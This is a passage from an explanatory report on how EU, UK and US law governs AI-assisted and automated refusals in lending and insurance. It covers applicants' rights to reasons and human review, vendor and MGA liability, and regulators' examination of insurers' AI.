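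Trade secrets can still limit what the applicant sees, but the firm can't decide that for itself. It has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling also rejected an Austrian provision that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

An Austrian court had already ruled in the woman's favour in October 2019, in a dispute over a €10 phone contract. The CJEU answered more than five years later, and few refused applicants would persist that long.

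### Changes to Article 22 that may not happen

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening several parts of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would shift Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EU governments seem to have resisted this change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft of their compromise left the change out. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing.

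The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists no change to Article 22 among the main changes, and explains that negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position. For now, Article 22 applies as the court has interpreted it.

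The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumer borrowers a broader right. When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation, give their point of view and have the lender review the decision. This applies even if an employee approved the refusal. The directive doesn't cover business loans, mortgages or insurance.

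### What the AI Act will add

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, whether the system assists or decides. These uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit category excludes software that detects financial fraud.

The list does not include car, home or commercial insurance, such as the bakery's fire policy. An insurer that lets an AI agent refuse drivers therefore has no high-risk duties under the insurance category, but an insurer whose agent only helps a person price life cover has them. The GDPR and ordinary insurance regulation still apply to the unlisted lines.

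Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome. It has to meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing human assessment.
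- It performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, even if it meets the last condition, as most underwriting assistants seem to. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's health, reliability or economic situation. A tool that sorts the owner's uploads into pay slips and bank statements might be exempt, but an agent that reads those documents and summarises how risky a borrower she is would be profiling her, even if it could not approve or refuse the loan.

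Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override or disregard its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the lending experiments suggest is difficult. Article 14 doesn't require a person to decide each case, so a lender could run a high-risk system autonomously and still comply, as long as the oversight was effective.

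Article 86 is the most useful provision for a refused applicant. If a firm bases a seriously harmful decision about her on a high-risk system's output, she can ask the firm to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if an underwriter made the final decision, so it covers assisted refusals that fall outside Article 22.

But applicants will have to wait for these high-risk duties, which were originally due in August 2026. The EU adopted amendments on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so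 it probably won't be of much practical use before then either.

### Britain allows the decision and lets the applicant challenge it

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed the rule on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which apply to decisions made from 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, says the law has moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

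A German lender can let software refuse applicants only under one of the three exceptions, while a British lender can usually do so if it has a lawful basis for using the data and offers the safeguards in the Act's *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*. The British lender must give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use health data are still strictly limited, so a British life insurer has less freedom than a lender.

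These safeguards apply only to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but firms have to consider how far profiling produced the decision, as *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules* notes. The government can also specify in regulations what does or doesn't count.

The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and consulted on it until 29 May. It was still a draft in June. Under the draft, decisions about access to credit can count as significant, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* adds that the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning.

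The ICO's position on recruitment gives a better idea of what meaningful involvement requires. According to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. An underwriter who approves refusals in batches of 200 would probably fail this test.

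In its draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement" by British firms. Some applicants have probably missed out on safeguards because a firm treated a nominal review as a real one. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment when they interpret the new test, but it doesn't bind them, because the CJEU decided it after Britain left the EU.

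An applicant has fewer rights if a person really did decide her case. If a consumer lender refuses her because of a credit agency's information, it must tell her so and name the agency. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination whether a person or software makes the decision, with some exceptions for insurance. She can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, as can very small businesses. The bakery has eight employees, so it would qualify if its turnover was low enough.

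### American lenders must give reasons

US federal law treats human and automated decisions almost identically. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Larger businesses applying for credit have weaker protections and must request the reasons in writing.

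Under Regulation B, which implements ECOA, a lender can't give "failed to achieve a qualifying score" as a reason for its decision. It has to name the main factors it actually considered.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this rule to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that a lender can't excuse itself by arguing that its algorithm is too complex to explain. In 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from the CFPB's sample form if that wasn't the real reason. Suppose a model gives the owner a lower score because her payments to flour suppliers vary from month to month. Ticking "insufficient income" would be wrong, and she might waste a year trying to earn more as a result.

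These circulars may no longer carry much weight. They were only guidance, and the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, and none of them affects that duty.

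The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice when a lender or insurer acts against someone because of a consumer report, such as a credit report. The notice must name the agency that supplied the report and explain the applicant's right to get a free copy and dispute errors. If the firm used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

The notice must also state that the agency did not make the decision and can't explain it. This is almost the opposite of SCHUFA, where the European court held that the agency's score could itself be the decision and that the agency might have to explain it. The American approach is simpler for the applicant, who knows to ask the lender for reasons and the agency for corrections. But it works only if the lender knows enough about the score to give her the real reasons.

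### When a high price requires a notice

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers insurance for personal or household use, but generally not a commercial policy like the bakery's. It applies to higher prices as well as refusals. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a new customer's first premium can count as an increase if it is higher than what she would have paid had the insurer not considered her credit history.

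Suppose a car insurer charges $1,200 a year to someone with a neutral credit score. It charges a car owner with a worse score $1,350 and must send her a notice. Her neighbour, whose score is neutral, pays $1,200 and gets no notice, although he would pay only $900 with an excellent score. He may never learn that his credit history is costing him $300 a year.

State insurance law limits the price itself. Rates generally must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Under this standard, an insurer may charge two people different prices if their risks differ, but not if their risks are essentially the same. States also ban particular factors, such as race. Some states, including California, require insurers to give reasons for refusing personal cover or to tell applicants that they can ask for them.

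These rules apply to an agent just as they do to an underwriter with a rating manual. Compliance may be harder to check with an agent because its answers can vary at random. If the agent quoted one driver $1,200 and another with the same risk $1,350, the insurer would have trouble justifying the difference by the drivers' expected claims.

### Discrimination that nobody intended

Discrimination law usually distinguishes treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race from applying a neutral rule that affects one group more than others. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact. Suppose a lending model penalises people who have moved house recently. As a result, it refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 15% from another, although the two groups repay equally well. Even if nobody at the lender wanted that result, a disparate-impact claim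 would require the lender to justify the rule.

In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The amended rule states that ECOA doesn't provide for disparate-impact claims. Orrick reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the rule. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

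Direct evidence of that kind is especially hard to find when software makes the decision. A prejudiced loan officer might send a revealing email, but a model trained on past loans has no intentions, and the people who built it may never have considered the applicant's ethnic group. The change therefore probably weakens protection most for applicants refused by software, although the rule also applies to human decisions.

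Lenders can still face disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, so mortgage lenders in particular still have to test for it. States can enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did in its 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest. It is also unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement*.

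### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required firms to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law, signed on 14 May 2026, drops that duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and focuses instead on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*).

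Colorado's new duties apply when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. An AI agent can do that without making the final decision, so the law should cover many assisted refusals. The firm must notify people beforehand and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, according to *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026), a summary by the security company Bright Defense. *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, lists lending and insurance among the areas covered. The law also has new exemptions, so it may not apply to every lender and insurer.

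Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless x.AI's legal challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. An applicant who never receives the explanation she is owed can complain to the attorney general, but she can't sue under this law.

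A separate Colorado law from 2021 prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race or other protected characteristics. The state's insurance regulator has applied it to one type of insurance at a time, beginning with life insurance.

### The same refusal in different places

Suppose a lender's AI agent recommends refusing the owner a personal loan, and a loan officer approves the refusal after three seconds. In Britain she should get the safeguards for automated decisions, because the officer's involvement wasn't meaningful. In the EU, Article 22 probably applies if low scores nearly always lead to refusals. In Ohio the lender owes her reasons however long the officer spent on the decision.

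If the officer spends thirty minutes on the file and regularly disagrees with the agent, the owner loses the British safeguards and probably her rights under Article 22. In Ohio, she still has a right to reasons. In Colorado, from 2027, she might also get an explanation and a further human review, since the agent could have materially influenced the decision even if the officer made it carefully.

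The table covers individuals who are refused a personal loan or life insurance. "Assisted" means a person had real power over the outcome.

| Refusal | Who must give reasons | Who must offer human review | What the applicant can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, assisted | Consumer lenders, on request, if the credit check involved automated processing; from December 2027, also firms using high-risk AI | Consumer lenders, on request, if the credit check involved automated processing; insurers have no general duty | Wrong personal data, discrimination, and whether the person really decided |
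| EU, autonomous | The firm, or the credit agency if the lender draws strongly on its score | Whoever made the automated decision, if it relied on a contract or consent | The decision itself, and whether any exception allowed it |
| UK, assisted | No general duty, but a consumer lender must name a credit agency whose information led to the refusal | Nobody | Wrong personal data, discrimination, unfair treatment, and whether human involvement was meaningful |
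| UK, autonomous | The firm must provide information about the decision | The firm, on request | The decision itself, as well as data errors, discrimination and unfair treatment |
| US, assisted | Lenders; insurers in some states, and any insurer that used a consumer report must send a notice | Nobody under federal law; from 2027, firms covered by Colorado's law if AI materially influenced the decision | Errors in a consumer report, and unlawful discrimination |
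| US, autonomous | The same firms as for an assisted refusal | Nobody under federal law; from 2027, firms covered by Colorado's law | Errors in a consumer report, and unlawful discrimination |

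## How much responsibility falls on vendors and intermediaries?

The bakery lost its cover because of a flood lookup that came from a supplier. Blaming the supplier would be a weak answer to the bakery's owner or the regulator, because most legal duties for underwriting fall on the company that issues the policy or makes the loan. NAIC's draft *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) states that insurers "remain fully responsible" for complying with insurance law when they use someone else's data or models.

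The applicant never dealt with the supplier and usually doesn't know its name. The regulator licenses the insurer and can penalise it, but may have no power over a software company. The insurer also chose the supplier's lookup, decided how much to rely on it and would have collected the premium. If buying a system transferred the insurer's duties to applicants and regulators to the seller, any insurer could avoid them by putting its model into a separate company.

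The insurer may be able to recover its losses from the supplier afterwards by suing for breach of contract or claiming under an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's loss. But a contract between the two companies can't take away the rights of a bakery that never signed it.

### What Massachusetts required of Earnest

The student lender Earnest built its own underwriting models instead of using a vendor's, but its July 2025 settlement with Massachusetts shows how much a lender has to know about a model, whoever built it.

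Earnest's models recommended whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the lender's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. In practice, underwriters could override the models on both approval and price until 2018, with no written policy on when to do so and no set way of recording it. An underwriter could, for instance, offer a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. The attorney general alleged that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes as a result.

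Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A separate rule, in place until June 2023, automatically refused anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green-card holder. Earnest allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. It also designed a later model at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, so the underwriters' inconsistencies could have carried over into that model.

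Earnest also allegedly gave some applicants the wrong reasons for refusing them. Employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu, and if the real reason wasn't listed, they picked another. Later, when a model failed to generate a specific reason for a refusal, an employee had to work out the reason without any insight into how the model had decided. A lender that bought its model would probably find this even harder, since the people who understood the model would work for another company.

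Earnest denied the allegations, and the settlement isn't an admission. It agreed to pay $2.5 million and to:

- stop using the college default rate, school rankings and the immigration rule;
- test its models and automatic refusal rules for fair lending every year;
- keep an inventory of its models and the data behind them;
- document human and automated underwriting decisions, and keep the records for four years;
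- put controls on underwriters' overrides;
- use interpretable models, and check that the reasons in each refusal notice are accurate.

Earnest must also report regularly on its compliance (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

These terms would still apply if Earnest outsourced its models. The settlement defines a model as any algorithmic tool "used by Earnest", so a purchased one counts. Earnest may hire an outside firm to help review its compliance but remains fully responsible for that compliance. It also may not knowingly let a third party do anything on its behalf that the settlement forbids Earnest to do.

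### Outsiders who can already bind an insurer

Insurers let outsiders accept risks for them long before software could do it. An insurer can delegate underwriting authority to a managing general agent (MGA), a firm that sells and underwrites policies in the insurer's name. At Lloyd's, such a firm is called a coverholder. The contract between the insurer and the firm is a binding authority agreement.

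The agreement works much like the authority limit of the bakery's underwriter, but for a whole company. It typically lists the classes of business and territories the MGA may accept, the largest sum it may insure, how it must set prices and which policy wording it must use. It also caps the total premium for the period, often a year, and may name the individuals who can bind. The MGA sends the insurer regular lists, known as bordereaux, of the policies it has issued, the premiums and the claims. The insurer audits a sample of the files.

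Many states have adopted some form of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) model law on managing general agents (MGAs). The model law requires a written contract between the insurer and the MGA, and on-site reviews by the insurer of the MGA's underwriting and claims operations at least twice a year. It also treats the MGA's acts as the acts of the insurer.

Suppose an MGA may insure up to $1,000,000 at any one address but binds the bakery at $1,070,000. The insurer will usually owe the bakery the full cover, just as it would if its own underwriter had exceeded her limit. If the owner's broker knew about the limit, the insurer has a better chance of avoiding liability, and the bakery might have to sue the MGA instead.

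If a fire then destroys everything, the insurer pays $1,070,000 and seeks to recover the money from the MGA. How much it can recover depends on what it would have done if the MGA had referred the case. If it would have refused the bakery, it can argue that the breach cost it the whole claim, less the premium. If it would have readily accepted the extra $70,000, the breach may have cost it nothing. Either way, the insurer may be able to end the agreement, which would also end the MGA's commission.

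### Could software hold a binding authority?

An AI agent that binds policies within limits, keeps a log and is subject to checks looks a lot like a managing general agent (MGA). The comparison is useful for designing controls, but it is weaker once something has gone wrong.

| | Managing general agent | Software agent run by the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Terms of a contract, which the MGA can break | Can be part of the binding tool, which refuses anything above them |
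| Reporting | Periodic lists of policies and claims | Can be a log of every case, as it happens |
| Audit | Visits and samples of files | Samples, and reruns of any file with one fact changed |
| Expiry | Ends on a set date unless the parties renew it | Runs until someone switches it off |
| After a breach | The insurer can sue; the regulator can act against the MGA's licence | The insurer can change the software and perhaps claim against its vendor |

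Software is easier to restrict and monitor than another company. The insurer could also make the agent's authority to bind coverage expire every year unless someone reviews its results and renews it.

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no licence to lose or assets to pay a claim with. If it binds $1,070,000 because someone left the limit out of the binding tool, the insurer that deployed it is responsible for the breach. The software also has none of the incentives that make a managing general agent (MGA) careful even when the insurer isn't checking, such as the risk of losing its contract or its business.

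An insurer could reply that it doesn't sue its own underwriters for the cost of a fire either. This suggests that an AI agent is financially more like an employee than an MGA, since the insurer bears the loss whether the agent or an employee made the decision. The insurer can, however, discipline an employee.

The comparison becomes much closer if a software company gets licensed as an MGA and signs the binding authority agreement itself. The insurer can then hold a company with assets responsible, and its contractual rights depend less on whether people or AI agents do the work.

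An MGA might also use a vendor's AI agent to exercise the authority an insurer has given the MGA. The insurer would hold the MGA to the binding authority agreement, and the MGA would have to seek to recover any losses from the vendor. If the agreement names three people who may bind cover, it is debatable whether an AI agent that binds on its own is a tool those people use or an unauthorised fourth underwriter. The insurer and the MGA should settle that in the agreement before the AI agent issues any policies.

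### When a program makes the promise

The bakery's owner could also be dealing directly with an insurer's software, which offers her a policy that the insurer never meant to sell. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under Section 14, a contract can be formed without a human on the insurer's side. In the version on the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* page, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and so can an electronic agent and a person.

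The official commentary to this Act treats an "electronic agent" as a tool and attributes what it does to the person or company using it. It isn't an agent in the legal sense of someone who represents another party. The term covers a website with fixed rules as well as a language-model agent.

Section 14 establishes that software can form a contract, but a court would still have to decide whether the software in a particular case made a firm offer or only gave an estimate. Under the section's third rule, the ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms (Kentucky's version is copied in Justia's *369.114 Automated transaction*). The section also does not help an applicant whom the software refused, because a refusal forms no contract.

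Suppose the agent should charge the bakery $5,200 a year but offers $520, and the owner accepts. The Act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with software. If the owner had mistyped her answers and the website had given her no chance to correct them, she could cancel, as long as she told the insurer promptly and hadn't benefited from the policy. The Act gives the insurer no similar right when its own software makes the mistake, so it has to rely on the general law of mistake.

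Under that law, whether the insurer can get out of the contract depends partly on what the owner should have realised. If other insurers had quoted her between $5,000 and $6,000, she had good reason to suspect that $520 was an error. If the quote had been $4,700, she would probably think she had found a good deal, and the insurer would have a hard time getting out of the contract.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned wrong information from an airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, but according to another page on the site, he couldn't. Air Canada refused the discount and denied liability for the chatbot's answer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that defence because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.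 It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

People often cite Moffatt v. Air Canada as showing that a chatbot's promises bind the company, but a small-claims tribunal decided it on the narrower ground of negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had relied on what the chatbot told him. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, even in Canada.

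The reasoning could still matter to an insurer whose chatbot tells the bakery's owner that her policy covers floods when it doesn't. She might claim what she lost by relying on the answer, such as the chance to buy flood cover elsewhere. She would have more trouble making the insurer pay as if the policy covered floods, because many American courts won't let a misstatement, by a chatbot or a human, expand what a policy covers.

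### When an applicant can sue the vendor

Derek Mobley applied for jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time, often within minutes, according to Chang (2026). In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. He alleges that its software discriminates by race, age and disability.

American employment law mostly regulates employers, so Mobley had to explain why it should apply to a software vendor. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) lists his three theories: Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or the employers' agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting his attempt to hold Workday liable.

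In July 2024 the court let the agent theory proceed, finding it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional functions of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that the ruling relied heavily on how much automation and decision-making authority the software had.

If other courts take the same approach, a vendor's exposure to liability will depend on whether its system assists the insurer or makes decisions for it. A vendor whose program rejects applicants will be more exposed than one whose program summarises the bakery's claims history, because rejecting applicants is a larger part of the insurer's function. Advertising a product as an autonomous underwriter may therefore give a future plaintiff evidence against the vendor. The insurer's own responsibility stays much the same whether the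 system assists or decides.

In May 2025 the court in Mobley v. Workday allowed Mobley to represent other applicants aged 40 or over on the age-discrimination claim. Chang puts the number of applications involved at about 1.1 billion, though one person can submit many. Workday can ask the court to reconsider once the parties have exchanged evidence, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that a separate request for class certification was also pending. On 6 March 2026 the court ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that this order changed very little. The case was still pending in late April, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability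 for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026). None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

*Mobley* interprets employment statutes, so it doesn't apply directly to underwriting. In lending, an applicant might not need to argue that the vendor is the lender's agent. Regulation B defines a creditor to include anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions, including setting the terms. A vendor whose model sets interest rates could plausibly meet that definition. However, the vendor generally isn't responsible for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the violation.

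Tenant screening is a closer example than hiring. A lawsuit alleged that SafeRent, which scores rental applicants for landlords, produced scores that discriminated against Black and Hispanic people who used housing vouchers. In 2023 a federal court in Massachusetts allowed housing-discrimination claims against SafeRent to proceed, and the company later settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. But most American insurance statutes address insurers and the people who sell insurance, so a bakery would find it much harder to sue the supplier of a flood score.

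### What insurance regulators want from vendors

Regulators are trying to get more information from vendors without relieving insurers of responsibility. In December 2025, NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* proposed rules for data and models that insurers use in pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing and fraud detection. Vendors would have had to register with a state before insurers could use their products there, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*. Life insurers argued in NAIC's *Framework Comments* (2026) that a compulsory system was unnecessary.

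The July 2026 draft is much narrower. It covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes home, car and most commercial policies. Registration is voluntary. A vendor that registers would describe how it governs its data and models, list the insurers that have bought them, and commit to answering regulators' questions by set deadlines. Each year, a senior leader would have to attest that the vendor's governance works and that its products comply with the law in every state where insurers use them.

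Registration is voluntary under the draft, but if a vendor won't give a regulator the information it asks for, the regulator may prohibit insurers from using the vendor's data or model in that state.

Such a ban would also hurt the insurer, which could lose a system its underwriting depends on. The insurer therefore has good reason to get the vendor's cooperation in writing before it buys.

The supplier of the bakery's flood score would count as an underwriting data vendor. Under the draft, it should document the accuracy and completeness of its data and explain how consumers can see and correct their records. That explanation might have helped the owner fix the address more than any right she has against the insurer, if someone had told her which company supplied the record.

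The draft isn't final. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records that the working group heard comments on the draft on 12 August but did not vote to adopt it. NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* page lists another session for 16 November. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that the group may produce a model law in 2026 or 2027, which would apply only in states that passed it.

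Lenders face similar attention. In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework for examining how firms use AI. The framework singles out agentic and third-party AI for heightened scrutiny, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026).

### How mortgage lenders hand back part of the risk

Mortgage lending has the best-developed system for shifting responsibility by contract. A lender that sells a loan to Fannie Mae makes representations and warranties, which are promises that the loan meets Fannie Mae's rules and that the information in the file is accurate. If a promise is false, Fannie Mae can make the lender buy the loan back or cover the loss, even if the lender acted in good faith.

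These promises used to make lenders nervous about loans they had sold years earlier. Since 2013, Fannie Mae has released lenders from some of them once the borrower has made payments reliably for a set period, usually three years. In 2016 it also began offering relief from the first day for facts its own automated system had checked.

Under this programme, Desktop Underwriter compares the borrower's stated income, employment or assets with data from approved suppliers, such as payroll records. If the system validates the income, Fannie Mae gives up its right to enforce the lender's warranty about that income. The lender must follow the system's instructions and can't ignore evidence that contradicts the data.

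Suppose Fannie Mae buys a loan, the borrower defaults, and the sale of the house leaves a loss of $60,000. Her file listed her income as $8,000 a month, but she earned $6,000. If the lender's employee misread her pay slips, Fannie Mae can demand that the lender buy back the loan, and the lender loses the $60,000. If Desktop Underwriter validated the $8,000 using an incorrect payroll record, Fannie Mae generally bears the loss.

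The relief covers only what the system validated. The lender's other promises still stand, for example that the borrower didn't hide a debt or that the loan complied with the law. Because the warranty is made to Fannie Mae, relief from it doesn't change the borrower's rights and is no defence to a discrimination claim.

Fannie Mae can make this offer because it chooses the data suppliers, runs the system, sees the results of millions of loans and has the money to cover losses from errors. An insurer could ask its own vendor for something similar, such as a promise to pay for losses caused by wrong address matches made with more than 90% confidence. A small vendor would have trouble covering those losses.

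### What vendors promise in their contracts

Most contracts between insurers and underwriting vendors are confidential, but the standard terms of the companies that supply the underlying language models are public, and they give the buyer little protection. Under the business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025, the customer is responsible for checking whether the output is accurate and suitable for its purpose. Both companies offer to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims, but that would not help an insurer that wrongly refused an applicant. Their terms generally cap liability at about a year's fees, and neither gives an ordinary customer the right to inspect how the model works.

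A cap on a vendor's liability can leave the insurer with most of the loss, even if the vendor was entirely to blame. If an insurer pays a vendor $200,000 a year and a fault in the vendor's agent causes $1.5 million in losses from risks it should have declined, a cap of twelve months' fees would limit the insurer's recovery to 13% of the loss.

The vendors' position is defensible. In the earlier example based on Roy and Singh's test, wrong acceptances cost the insurer an average of $40 per case. A vendor that took on the underwriting losses would have to charge well over $40 per application and would in effect be running a small insurance business.

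Model suppliers also restrict autonomous underwriting. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including insurance and credit, without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review insurance and financial decisions before they become final, at least in consumer-facing products. An insurer that lets an agent refuse applicants could therefore comply with the law and still breach its contract with the model supplier. It might not know this if it bought the agent from another vendor that had agreed to the supplier's terms.

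Large insurers can negotiate their contracts with vendors. The most useful terms for underwriting are probably specific: a minimum accuracy on an agreed test, notice before the vendor changes the model, access to the records behind each decision, and a higher liability cap for data errors. The NAIC's model bulletin already encourages insurers to seek audit rights and a vendor's promise to cooperate with regulators. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires broad access and audit rights in contracts for technology that supports an insurer's critical functions. Mondaq expects American insurers to pass more of their documentation, audit and disclosure duties down to vendors and MGAs.

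An audit right is most useful when the insurer knows what to look for. Visiting the flood supplier's offices wouldn't have revealed the bakery's problem, but running 500 known addresses through the lookup probably would have.

### Does anyone insure the mistake?

A vendor or MGA with few assets might still be able to pay for its errors through professional-indemnity insurance, called errors-and-omissions insurance in the United States. This covers claims that a firm did its professional work badly. Traditional policies often don't mention AI, so whether they cover an AI agent's mistake depends on how they define professional services and whose acts they include.

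Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims from liability policies. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions and directors' liability policies, covering claims that arise from any actual or alleged use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the Verisk exclusions have little bearing on claims by applicants who were wrongly refused.

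Other insurers sell cover for AI errors as a separate product. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began offering cover through Lloyd's for losses when a model performs worse than expected. The price depends on how the model performs in tests beforehand. An insurer could learn about its vendor by asking whether anyone has agreed to insure the vendor's agent, and what level of accuracy would trigger a payout.

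An exclusion as broad as Berkley's doesn't distinguish between assisted and autonomous decisions. Suppose an MGA's underwriter approves an AI agent's draft that leaves out the bakery's old wiring, and the insurer sues the MGA after the fire. The MGA's own insurer could refuse to pay because an AI agent wrote the draft, even though the MGA may have assumed that its policy still covered the underwriter's mistakes.

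## What must a firm be able to show an examiner?

A state insurance examiner can ask how an insurer controls its AI even if no applicant has complained or sued. A financial examination checks whether the insurer can pay claims, while a market conduct examination checks how it treats customers. In 2025 and 2026, the NAIC wrote a common set of questions about AI for both.

Regulators renamed the questionnaire from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Examiners can use whichever parts they need. The supplement isn't a certification programme, a rating system or a new law.

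### From pilot to version 7.0

NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) lists ten states that agreed to test the questions on insurers based there. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* lists twelve, adding Louisiana and California. Ohio isn't on either list, so the bakery's insurer probably didn't take part.

NAIC had planned to start in January 2026, but according to its minutes, the states have been engaged since March (NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026)). Some states added the questions to an examination they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change the wording, which would make insurers' answers harder to compare across states.

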